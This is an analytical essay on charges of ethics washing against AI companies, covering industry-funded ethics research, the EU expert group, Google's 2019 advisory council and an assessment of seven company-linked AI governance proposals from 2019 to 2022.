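AI companies have released findings that reflect badly on their products, and Strauss and colleagues list several. Anthropic researchers reported in 2022 that more training on human feedback could make a model worse in some respects, for example by strengthening the political views it expressed. In 2023 another Anthropic team found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one. In a 2024 paper, Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's models for dangerous abilities and rated persuasion as the most advanced of those they tested for. DeepMind researchers had earlier published a widely cited catalog of the harms that language models could cause.

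These papers show that companies do not publish only good news, but they harm their publishers less than they may appear to. Every major developer trained models on human feedback, so a flaw in the method did not send customers to a competitor, and a company that describes a problem early can present itself as the one best placed to solve it. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a harsher version of this argument when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators. Taken too far, the argument leaves companies no way to publish honestly, because any finding, good or bad, can be dismissed as self-serving. A fairer test is whether the finding would hurt the publisher more than its rivals.

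Findings about how one company's product affects identifiable users would pass that test more easily, and the best-known examples became public without the company's consent. Meta's research on how Instagram affected some teenagers' mental health came out in 2021 because Frances Haugen, an employee, copied the documents and gave them to regulators and the press. Meta replied that the coverage misrepresented the research. It said that for most of the problems covered, more of the teenage girls who were struggling with them said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

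## Ethics washing: the charge, the evidence and the replies

A company can publish honest research on the harms of AI without changing its products. Critics accuse a company of ethics washing when it uses ethics work to look responsible, or to fend off binding rules, without changing its conduct to match. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 to describe hotels that saved money on laundry by asking guests to reuse towels for the sake of the environment.

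Ethics washing requires ethical claims, so a company that makes none is not ethics washing, even if it behaves worse than one that makes them. Some writers also require an intention to mislead. Outsiders can rarely prove intent, so comparing what a company announces with what it then does is more practical.

### Publicity, substitution and technical fixes

The simplest version of the charge is that ethics work is publicity. *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (Biopolitical Philosophy, 2026) argues that AI companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest project, while refusing any change that would slow development or reduce profits. It also calls the idea that such companies have a legitimate interest in ethics naive, but this is a general claim about motives and not evidence about any one company.

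*When There's no Fun in Funding*, by Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues, gives a more careful account, in which companies enlist ethicists whose conclusions will not significantly affect whether a technology goes ahead. In one example, based on a real case, a law professor refused to advise a digital surveillance project because she thought it conflicted with human rights. She later learned that the project had won its grant with an application that listed her as its ethics adviser.

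A second version of the charge is that ethics is used as a substitute for law. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate had turned to ethics as the easier option, and that it was becoming the new form of industry self-regulation. His example was a conference panel where a member of DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company acted and blamed the British government for a scandal over health data on 1.6 million people. DeepMind had received the data without a legal basis. Wagner also criticized the European Commission for planning to base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charter was already law, and he feared that restating it as voluntary guidance would make legal rights look optional.

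Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, sat on the expert group that wrote those guidelines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 26 of the group's 52 members came from companies or their lobbying associations and four were ethics experts. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando had the task of listing things nobody should do with AI in Europe. Their list included scoring citizens and identifying people automatically by facial recognition. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and neither appears in the final text of April 2019. Metzinger (2019) told a panel at the European Parliament that no non-negotiable red lines were left. He also told university leaders that spring, according to Times Higher Education, that companies were cultivating ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation.

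There is good evidence that industry weakened the text. Ursula Pachl, who represented a European consumer organization in the group, also said that the head of a technology lobbying association had worked to remove the red lines. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who had helped Metzinger draft some unsuccessful passages, shared Metzinger's disappointment. But companies did not make all the cuts. A section on long-term risks was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *“Ethics washing” made in Europe*, Metzinger called the result the best in the world on the subject, though he was not proud of it.

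The evidence that the debate held back legislation is weaker. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines on time, a delay of some months. In 2024, after five years of ethics guidelines, the EU still adopted the AI Act, a binding law that bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring.

The third version of the charge is that company-backed ethics reduces moral and political problems to technical ones. In *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, Tafani connects this to two assumptions that suit large technology companies: that the technology will arrive whatever people decide, and that social problems have engineering solutions. Herzog and colleagues worry that research on the accountable use of self-driving cars could crowd out research on whether anyone needs them. According to a summary of his work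 by the University of Michigan's Ford School, Ben Green wants tech ethics to examine the power of the people involved instead of claiming to be a body of objective principles.

This version fits the definition of ethics washing least well. An engineer who makes a facial recognition system equally accurate for all races has changed the product, and may have done so sincerely. The complaint is that the company then presents the improvement as an answer to a different question, such as whether police should use the system at all.

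### Ochigame's argument about lobbying

Rodrigo Ochigame combined all three versions in *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019). He had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab under the lab's director, Joichi Ito. He stopped working there in August 2019, after Ito acknowledged taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

Ochigame wrote that a government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that hardly affect profits, or restrict and ban its use. Technology companies tend to accept either of the milder choices and oppose restriction. His argument that "ethical AI" helped them runs as follows:

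1. Companies promoted voluntary principles and technical safeguards.
2. They funded the academics who developed these ideas.
3. The resulting work favored adjusting controversial technologies over prohibiting them.
4. The work therefore served the companies' lobbying against legal restrictions.

In 2018 Microsoft published ethical principles for AI, Facebook announced a tool for finding bias, Google published its recommended practices and IBM released a set of fairness tools. In the same year the press revealed Google's work on a military vision system and Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police. The timing suggests that the companies were responding to criticism and calls for regulation, but it doesn't prove that this was their purpose.

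The funding is also documented, although less of it came directly from companies than the argument implies. Facebook gave $7.5 million for an ethics center in Munich, and Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million research program on fairness with the US National Science Foundation. But Ochigame's account centers on a $27 million fund run by MIT and Harvard, most of which came from two technology investors, Pierre Omidyar and Reid Hoffman. The fund still had close ties to the industry, since Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and the fund's first director had led public policy on AI at Google. Omidyar also funds The Intercept, which published Ochigame's article, and the article discloses this.

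Ochigame's claim about the content of the research has the weakest support. He says that most well-funded work favored adjustment, but he gives no count. His own group is a counterexample, because it had the fund's support and concluded that courts should not use algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial. The AI Now Institute, which criticized the industry, had also taken money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. The pattern he describes also has a less political reason, which is that computer scientists know how to measure and reduce an error rate, but few are trained to decide what the law should forbid.

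Ochigame's best evidence for his conclusion about lobbying concerns the Partnership on AI, the nonprofit that the large technology companies had founded. In November 2018 its staff asked academic members to help with a statement on a California bill that would replace cash bail and expand the use of algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk. The staff wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues objected that the draft treated the algorithms' problems as solvable with better data. The final statement added that many experts thought no one should be detained on a score alone, without a hearing, but it still set out minimum requirements for using the tools. Ito complained privately that the Partnership watered down what his laboratory tried to say.

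That episode shows an industry-founded group turning academics' opposition to a technology into conditions for its use. It shows little commercial gain, because, as Ochigame acknowledges, none of the major companies in the Partnership sold these tools. Facial recognition supports his argument better, since the companies did sell it. While San Francisco and three other cities passed bans in 2019, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

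Ochigame also describes a January 2019 meeting at which Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership, discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both said their original aims had been nobler. Their testimony is valuable because both had promoted the field, but it is public only through Ochigame, and neither man answered The Intercept's questions.

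The documented facts therefore support the claim that companies that wanted mild rules benefited from research on how to adjust their products, but they do not establish a coordinated plan across the field. Ochigame accepts that individual researchers could be sincere. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork told him that she had long cared about discriminatory advertising, and that Microsoft managers encouraged her fairness research because the company wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". He believed her intentions were honest, so the case looks like industrial selection, in which a company supports researchers whose work already suits its interests, rather than bad faith.

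### Google's nine-day council

In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (March 26, 2019), Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, named eight outsiders to advise the company on its hardest ethical problems. They included the privacy economist Alessandro Acquisti, the diplomat William Burns and Floridi, who had also served on the EU's expert group. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. According to Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, the council's subjects were to include military uses of AI and how AI could help authoritarian states.

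Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) reported that a group of Google employees published an open letter on April 1 demanding her removal over what they called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the petition, according to Common Dreams (2019). The same article quoted Meredith Whittaker, then at Google, condemning "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry". IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reported that Acquisti resigned, saying the council was not the right forum for him. On April 4 Google ended the council and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

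Commentators often cite the council as a leading case of ethics washing, but it never met, so nobody can know whether Google would have ignored its advice. The council's design is better evidence, because its members were to be unpaid volunteers who would meet only four times a year and make recommendations that Google's development teams could disregard. The employees' campaign centered on one member's views, and replacing her would have left the council just as weak.

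Joanna Bryson (2019), a computer scientist on the council, defended Google's choices. By her account, the company wanted people who knew things it did not, and who would be forceful and critical while still listening to one another. This is a reason to think Google sincerely wanted advice, but it leaves open whether anyone at the company would have had to act on it. The council's rules would have given its members less influence over Google in a year than the petition had in four days.

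### What companies write and how they work

A single failed council is weak evidence about the industry. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) covers 112 ethics documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. The documents include principles, guidelines and policy strategies, but not ordinary academic papers. Two people coded each document for 25 topics, scoring a topic 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing and 2 if it received real discussion. "Depth" in the table is the average of those scores.

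| Source of document | Number | Average pages | Topics covered (of 25) | Depth (0 to 2) | Discussed a specific law in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 54 | 39 | 16.6 | 1.02 | More than half |
| Nonprofits and universities | 32 | 46 | 15.5 | 1.02 | About 1 in 3 |
| Companies | 26 | 14 | 12 | 0.76 | About 1 in 5 |

Companies also consulted fewer people. About three-quarters of their documents came from a single organization or small committee, while about three-quarters of government documents had wider participation. Relative to other topics, companies gave more weight to bias and transparency, which they could claim to fix with technical measures. Governments emphasized jobs and economic growth, and nonprofits gave more attention than companies to accountability and misinformation.

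These results fit the charge that companies narrow the subject, but the documents' length complicates the comparison. Company documents were about a third as long as government ones and still covered 72% as many topics. When Schiff and colleagues left out topics a document did not mention, the average depth was similar for all three groups. Companies usually didn't discuss bias more than others did in absolute terms, but mostly said less about everything else.

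The figures on law are somewhat more informative because they bear on the charge that companies offer ethics in place of regulation, but they too have an ordinary explanation. Governments often wrote their documents to prepare for legislation, while companies wrote theirs for customers. Schiff and colleagues also considered recording whether each document proposed a way to monitor compliance, but found such proposals almost entirely absent in every sector. They studied what organizations wrote, so their results cannot show whether any company kept its promises.

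*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people who had to carry out technology companies' ethics promises. The researchers contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25, most of whom were doing or had done ethics work at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked on machine learning without an ethics role. Many others declined, often because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice. One of the study's four authors had a conflict of interest because they worked at Google, though the findings are unfavorable to large technology companies.

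Most interviewees said that product teams were friendly, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Ethics workers usually had no authority to require a change, and teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team if it interfered with a launch.

Companies also judged their staff by measures such as revenue and user numbers. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, but he never saw strong enough evidence. His team had three bosses in three months, so he had trouble learning what earlier staff had tried. Interviewees said raising concerns could endanger a career, and many pointed to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

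Ali and colleagues use the sociological term "decoupling" for this gap between a company's formal policies and its practices or results. They also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Of the six who answered, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that such a team can have little contact with the people who decide what to release.

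People with grievances may have been more willing to be interviewed, while nondisclosure agreements may have kept the worst stories out, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. The study still provides the most direct evidence for the charge, because it describes a failure to act on stated commitments. It gives much less support to the idea that anyone planned that failure, since deadlines, bonuses and reorganizations could cause it even in a company whose executives fully believed in their principles.

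### The replies

In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Elettra Bietti (2020) accepts that companies use ethics to defend self-regulation, but she objects to critics who respond by dismissing ethics itself, which she calls ethics bashing. In her view, these critics are wrong to treat moral philosophy as a communications strategy, to set it against political organizing, and to dismiss it as ivory-tower theorizing about practical problems. She regards moral philosophy as a form of inquiry that helps people evaluate competing policies, including a company's decision to set up an ethics board.

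Her reply is correct about the most sweeping critics. Someone who says the police should not use facial recognition is making a moral argument, and Ochigame makes several. But the reply does not clear any company of ethics washing, because a particular ethics board can be worthless even if ethics is worth doing. Wagner would not disagree, since he thinks both law and ethics can improve behavior and objects only when ethics replaces law.

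A more practical reply is that company ethicists have changed products. Ali and colleagues heard of successes, especially when ethics workers joined a project at the design stage. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and offered instead to help them make a better product. A few companies had begun to require an assessment at the start of development, with committee approval for any project classed as sensitive. In a statement to US senators, Tulsee Doshi said that Google developed policies from harms identified in its ethics reviews and used software to filter outputs that broke those policies.

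Doshi's statement is a company's description of its own procedures, so it carries less weight than the interviews. Both sources are evidence against the claim that company ethics is only publicity. They are a weaker answer to the complaint about technical fixes, because the interviewee who spoke of better products could hardly use that approach to argue that a product should not exist.

The interviews also complicate the claim that companies employ ethicists to prevent regulation. Interviewees broadly agreed that regulation, particularly with financial penalties, would make executives take ethics more seriously. Some worried about badly designed rules, but many wanted legal standards because they were tired of settling hard questions of fairness by themselves. A company's lobbyists may still oppose the laws its ethicists want.

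### How to recognize a symbolic ethics office

Wagner proposed that companies doing serious ethics work should involve the people affected early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain their decisions, and justify their choice of values. They should not offer ethics in place of legal rights, and they should say what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. These criteria are sensible, but a company could meet most of them and still ignore the advice it received.

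Business ethicists have addressed that weakness with a theory of power inside organizations that Hickson and colleagues published in 1971. Under this theory, a department has power if it deals with uncertainties that affect other departments, is hard to replace, and does central work. Work is central if it connects with the work of other departments and stopping it would quickly disrupt the organization's main business. An ethics office without such power is symbolic, even if its staff are able. Google's council would have failed the test because Google could close it without delaying the company's research.

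Outsiders can apply the test by asking a company which projects need the ethics office's approval, whether the office has ever refused it, and whether other departments obeyed. They can also ask about the office's budget, who can dismiss its members, and whether employees may criticize the company in public. A company that advertises its ethics office has taken on a duty to answer. Silence is some evidence of ethics washing, though it could also be due to legal caution.

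Passing the test does not fully clear a company. A powerful ethics office may be too small to review most products, or managers may exempt a product when a deadline is close. The office might even help to conceal misconduct. Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed improved products through persuasion alone, yet their teams would count as symbolic under the test. The test is best understood as a measure of whether the public can rely on an ethics office, since persuasion may stop working when the manager changes.

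The most useful evidence depends on the version of the charge. If ethics work is only publicity, a company's ethicists will rarely have delayed, changed or stopped a launch at a real cost in revenue. If ethics work is a substitute for law, the company will publish a principle and then lobby against a statute that would enforce it. Supporting such a statute would count against this version of the charge if the statute required more than the company already did.

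To test for a bias toward technical fixes, outsiders would need to know whether ethicists ever recommended leaving AI out of a product and whether managers agreed. Several people told Ali and colleagues about a problem for which leaving AI out was the right solution. Companies hold nearly all of this information, but they could publish how many projects their ethics offices review, change and refuse each year without revealing any trade secrets.

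## What company researchers proposed before 2023, and who stood to gain

A published proposal is easier to examine than an ethics office, because anyone can read the recommendation and see where its authors worked. Seven publications from 2019 to 2022 show what people in and around AI companies recommended before "Frontier AI Regulation" turned attention to licensing in 2023. The same five questions apply to each:

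1. Who would bear the cost?
2. Who would gain?
3. Did people without company ties propose the same thing?
4. Did the authors' firm adopt it?
5. What did the authors leave out, particularly on competition law, liability, copyright and labor?

A recommendation that helps the author's company and harms others is consistent with bias. But if independent researchers recommended it too, the author's financial interest isn't needed to explain it. A company's decision to adopt a recommendation is most informative when doing so goes against its interests, since it loses little by following advice that suits it.

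The answers are the author's reading of a chosen sample, and another reader might choose or judge differently. No published study appears to have coded the whole body of work. The sample leans heavily toward OpenAI: the company issued, or its staff co-wrote, five of the seven publications. Jack Clark co-wrote four, three while at OpenAI and one while at Anthropic.

### Staged release and cooperation between developers

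In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), nine of whose 15 authors worked at OpenAI, described this "staged release". It recommended that AI developers build frameworks for weighing the trade-offs of publication, infrastructure for letting outsiders study the risks of unreleased models, and channels for telling one another about unpublished work.

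OpenAI sold no AI models when it delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019, so the delay lost it no sales. It did create a profit-seeking arm that March and accept a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July. The delay hurt outside researchers, who could not study the full model until November unless OpenAI accepted them as partners, as it did four university groups. OpenAI got press attention and the power to choose those partners. "Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models", OpenAI's report on the release, acknowledges some of the danger, warning that private sharing should not unduly harm researchers with little computing power and that developers should avoid conflicts of interest when sharing models in commercial settings.

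People outside the companies behaved similarly. A team at the University of Washington and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI released its text generator, GROVER, in stages. A student in Munich rebuilt GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, while a group at Brown University published a similar model partly to show that others could. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of misuse, which would be expected if the delay worked or if the fear was exaggerated.

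A large Stanford-led survey, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), recommended a stricter version of staged release, in which a neutral board would decide who got early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering finding. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that staged release still had both supporters and critics that year. It also describes a case where the approach failed. Stability AI planned to host its image generator before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days. The industry-founded Partnership on AI (2024) still recommended limited external releases. OpenAI completed the staged release of GPT-2, but never published the weights of its successor, GPT-3.

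Cooperation between companies was the subject of a second OpenAI paper from 2019. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that if being first pays well, each company will spend less on safety than all of them would prefer. In their model, a company should maintain its safety spending when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Here *p* is the probability that a rival also maintains its spending. The other letters stand for the outcome's value to the company if both maintain spending (*a*), only the company does (*b*), only the rival does (*c*) or neither does (*d*).

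Suppose these are worth 3, 0, 4 and 1. The left side is then 3*p* and the right side is 3*p* + 1, so the company does better by cutting corners, however much it trusts its rival. If fines or lawsuits reduce the gain from cutting corners alone from 4 to 2, the right side falls to *p* + 1. The company then does better by maintaining safety if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

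A company's interest might enter in this example because trust between companies leaves them in charge, unlike fines and lawsuits. Askell and colleagues recommended four strategies: promoting accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation, working together on shared research problems, opening more of AI development to appropriate oversight, and rewarding high safety standards. Most of these strategies build trust, but the last includes legal penalties. They also discussed liability and job losses, and said that joint research must comply with competition law. They did not propose a specific liability rule or address copyright.

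All three authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation. OpenAI had far less money and computing power than Google, so it had reason to welcome a slower race, but so did anyone worried about safety. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had modeled the same race in 2016. The influence of OpenAI's employment may be more evident in the paper's caution about adversarial rhetoric and its remark that treating companies as driven by profit can be self-fulfilling. Both points follow from a model in which trust matters, but a critic of the industry would probably have given them less space.

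In 2018, OpenAI pledged that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The pledge left OpenAI to judge when a project qualified. In 2023, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in founding the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for shared safety work.

### Private regulators and public measurement

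*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments set the results AI regulation must achieve, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to find ways of achieving them. Companies in a regulated field would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. They could choose one based on price and convenience, and could switch to another, but the government could revoke the license of a regulator that missed its targets. Clark worked at OpenAI, and Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, listed OpenAI among her affiliations.

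The proposed market would have been much less comfortable for companies than self-regulation, which the authors criticized for leaving power "in the hands of commercial entities with a conflict of interest". The regulated companies would pay the fees, and governments would pay for at least part of the supervision. The new regulators would gain, and the authors said that OpenAI's own safety and policy team could become one. They were open about this, but they were still proposing a market in which their colleagues might make money.

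Two details would have helped the industry more broadly. In their example of commercial drones, the authors thought the new law would probably have to override other rules in the field. This would spare companies overlapping requirements but leave the public exposed if the private regulators failed. They also suggested that, if governments did not act, a consortium of companies could temporarily take the government's place and authorize its members' own internal units as regulators. These units would have to follow rules on independence, and a public agency would eventually take over. Until then, the arrangement would closely resemble self-regulation.

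One precedent the paper cites is Britain, which allowed competing regulators for lawyers in 2007. Most of those regulators grew out of the profession's self-governing bodies and went on regulating much as before, and a regulator staffed by former OpenAI employees might do the same. Clark and Hadfield also warned that competition between regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given kind of AI, which is close to the number developing the most capable models today.

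Hadfield had already written a 2017 book on the private supply of legal rules, so the idea did not begin with OpenAI's needs. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a longer treatment, adds that markets would bring regulators more information from everyday practice, but it has the same two authors and so is not independent support. OpenAI's team did not become a regulator. One member, Elizabeth Barnes, later founded METR, a testing nonprofit with no regulatory powers.

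By August 2021 Clark had moved to Anthropic, which was a few months old and had no product. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, which he wrote with Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge, recommended that governments build their own capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021). Governments would continuously test products for faults such as racial bias, track research progress, and monitor who controlled the necessary talent, data and computing power. A US standards agency had already tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019, so the proposal extended an existing public practice.

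Taxpayers would have paid for most of this, and public rankings would have hurt companies with poor products. The authors predicted that, without public measurement, companies would fund schemes that suited their commercial interests. They also feared that industry would capture the standards for assessing AI and "mark their own work", which makes it unlikely that they were set on protecting the industry.

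The 2021 paper was more lenient toward developers in a footnote, which said that governments would not seek more access to company information than an ordinary customer could expect. Inspectors would therefore have had to rely on published research to learn about models that were not on sale, which included all of Anthropic's at the time. The paper did mention the confidential sharing of information about security threats. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for much more, including at a minimum compulsory reports on AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers, so that officials learn about dangerous models before release. Five years of rapid progress could explain the difference. Still, the footnote is the part of the 2021 paper that most clearly spared Clark's employer trouble, and the paper thanked Anthropic's chief executive, among others, for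 discussion and feedback.

### Controlled access, which OpenAI was already selling

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an application programming interface, or API, which let customers' software use the model without downloading it.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) made the general case for this arrangement. It recommended that developers offer controlled interactions with their AI systems instead of distributing them openly. The developer would limit who could use a system and for what, and would stop users from altering or copying it to escape those limits. Toby Shevlane listed only the University of Oxford as his affiliation, so the paper does not appear to be company research, but he later worked at Google DeepMind.

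He argues that once a developer publishes a model, anyone can retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back if people find a harmful use. Publishing only part of the model seldom helps. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, released the chatbot DialoGPT without the code it needed to produce text. It produced nothing without that code, but users who found a substitute online had full use of it. With an API, by contrast, the developer can monitor how people use the model, block those who break the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

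Nearly every one of these controls also protects revenue. Keeping the weights private stops people from removing safeguards and from running the model without paying. Limits on the number of requests make it harder for criminals and competitors to train a copy on the model's answers. Reviewing customers' applications let OpenAI refuse spam, and would also have let it refuse products that might compete with its own. OpenAI discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, then released its own chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. There is no evidence that it discouraged them to limit competition, and such chatbots did carry risks. Shevlane acknowledged that commercial factors partly motivated the GPT-3 arrangement.

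Restricting open release would disadvantage developers of open-weight models, researchers who want to look inside a model, and academic laboratories that cannot afford to run servers for the public. Sellers of closed models would gain, and the public would too if the risks of open release were as serious as Shevlane feared.

One objection to controlled access is that it concentrates power in the companies that profit from it. Shevlane answered that open release gives people the freedom to use a technology but no say in how others use it. He added that wide availability does not necessarily help the weak, since anyone can buy handcuffs but the police still make the arrests. This is a good answer to people who equate downloading a model with democracy, but it does not show that a company should make the decisions, and Shevlane did not claim that it should. He suggested that governments or independent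 bodies could set the rules for access, that developers could be required to admit outside researchers, and that a shared platform could host models for laboratories that cannot host their own.

Those additions would have reduced OpenAI's control. It was already following the part of the proposal that suited its business, and it made the decisions about access itself. A legislator who cited the paper to support OpenAI's practice would have left out half of its proposal.

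In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models through APIs, issued a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). It recommended that developers prohibit misuse, reduce unintentional harm and collaborate with other interested parties. Developers might enforce their rules by limiting the rate of requests, filtering content, approving applications before launch and monitoring for unusual activity. The companies said they had based the principles on their experience of selling API access, but hoped the principles would also help developers who released models in other ways.

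That hope was only partly realistic. A month later BigScience, a research collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face, published a large open-weight model called BLOOM. Its license banned various harmful uses, but BigScience had no way to monitor for them. The joint statement was voluntary, so it placed no burden on BigScience, but a law copied from it would have favored the three companies that wrote it.

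Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and two university researchers welcomed the statement. One of the researchers, Percy Liang of Stanford, added that the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result, and called for more voices from academia, industry and civil society.

This is the only one of the seven publications that recommends standards for the industry's own workers. It says that developers should demand good conditions for the people who review model outputs and let them opt out of particular tasks. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that a contractor's employees in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labeling violent and sexual text for OpenAI. That work had ended a few months before the statement came out. The statement does not address liability, copyright or competition law.

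None of this makes the case for controlled access wrong. After about two years of running its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most, which it could hardly have learned without being able to observe how people used the model. It also reported that basic safety research had significant commercial benefits. When the same measure improves both safety and revenue, the fact that a proposal suits the company is almost no evidence of bias. The company's response to the parts that go against its interests is more informative.

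### Audits and computing power for academics

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) began with the problem that outsiders could not tell whether companies were following their ethics principles, which had fueled accusations of ethics washing. Of the report's 59 authors, ten listed OpenAI as an affiliation, five Google and one Intel. Most of the rest worked at universities and nonprofits. Being listed as an author implied agreement with everything in the report only for the five lead authors.

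Two of the ten recommendations in "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) look especially unwelcome to AI companies. One concerned third-party audits, and the other was for governments to "substantially increase" funding of computing power for academics so that they could check the industry's claims.

The proposed auditor would have privileged access to a company's private information, under security controls. The auditor would check the company's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness, and might examine where its data and labor came from. A bad result could drive away customers and attract regulators. The paper also said that private audits should complement government regulation rather than replace it, though replacing it would be the most convenient use of audits for a company.

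The actual recommendation was much milder, calling for a coalition to "create a task force to research options for conducting and funding third party auditing". No company would have had to admit an auditor. This restraint was reasonable because nobody had yet established how to audit an AI system, and a premature requirement might have produced worthless certificates. But a company could endorse the recommendation in full without exposing anything.

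*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* left open whether the audited companies, large firms in general or taxpayers should pay for audits. One option it mentioned was the regulatory market that two of its co-authors, Clark and Hadfield, had proposed. A footnote gave Adelard, a safety consultancy that employed another co-author, Heidy Khlaaf, as an example of an organization that could do audits. Her affiliation appeared on the first page, but the footnote did not mention the connection. Audit firms have a commercial interest in selling audits, as AI companies do in avoiding them.

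The proposal on computing power has a less obvious mix of interests. Academics with more computing power could reproduce company experiments, find flaws and publish them. But taxpayers would pay for it, and much of the money would go to companies that make chips or rent out computers. Intel and Google, which each employed co-authors, were in those businesses, as was Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Google's gains as a supplier might therefore have offset its losses as a developer. OpenAI did not rent out computers and would have faced better-equipped critics, so the recommendation was more clearly against its interest than Google's.

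People outside the companies also wanted shared computing for researchers and independent audits. Stanford academics campaigned for a national research cloud in 2020, and *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended auditing models before full release, with federal auditors as one possibility. In January 2024, the US government opened a pilot program of shared computing for researchers, with contributions from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

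OpenAI's record on the other recommendations is mixed. The report urged developers to hold "red team" exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and OpenAI brought in outside experts to do this before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The report, to which ten people at OpenAI had put their names, also called for at least one laboratory to measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail. Three years later, OpenAI gave no figure for computing power in its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

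### The answers side by side

The last column records subjects that the authors' recommendations do not address, even if the text mentions them elsewhere.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would gain | Similar ideas from outsiders? | Did the firm follow it? | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release (Solaiman and colleagues) | Researchers who had to wait | OpenAI; the public, if misuse was likely | Yes, the GROVER team | For GPT-2, not GPT-3 | Competition law, liability, copyright, labor |
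| Cooperation on safety (Askell and colleagues) | Developers, through slower releases | Developers that were behind; the public | Yes, at Oxford | In part | Copyright, labor, a specific liability rule |
| Private regulators (Clark and Hadfield) | Regulated companies and governments | New regulators, perhaps OpenAI staff | Yes, in Hadfield's earlier work | No | Copyright, labor, compensation for victims |
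| Audits and academic computing (Brundage and colleagues) | Taxpayers; payer for audits undecided | Academics, auditors, computing suppliers | Yes, at Stanford | Computing yes, audits only in part | Copyright, liability |
| Government monitoring (Whittlestone and Clark) | Taxpayers; companies with poor products | Governments; companies with good products | Yes, existing US government tests | A task for governments | Copyright, liability, competition law |
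| Controlled access (Shevlane) | Open-weight developers, academics | Sellers of closed models; the public, if open release is dangerous | The paper itself lists only Oxford | Not his employer; OpenAI did so already, without outside control | Competition law, liability, copyright, labor |
| Deployment practices (OpenAI, Cohere, AI21 Labs) | Open-weight developers, if made law | The three companies | In part | Largely existing practice | Competition law, liability, copyright |

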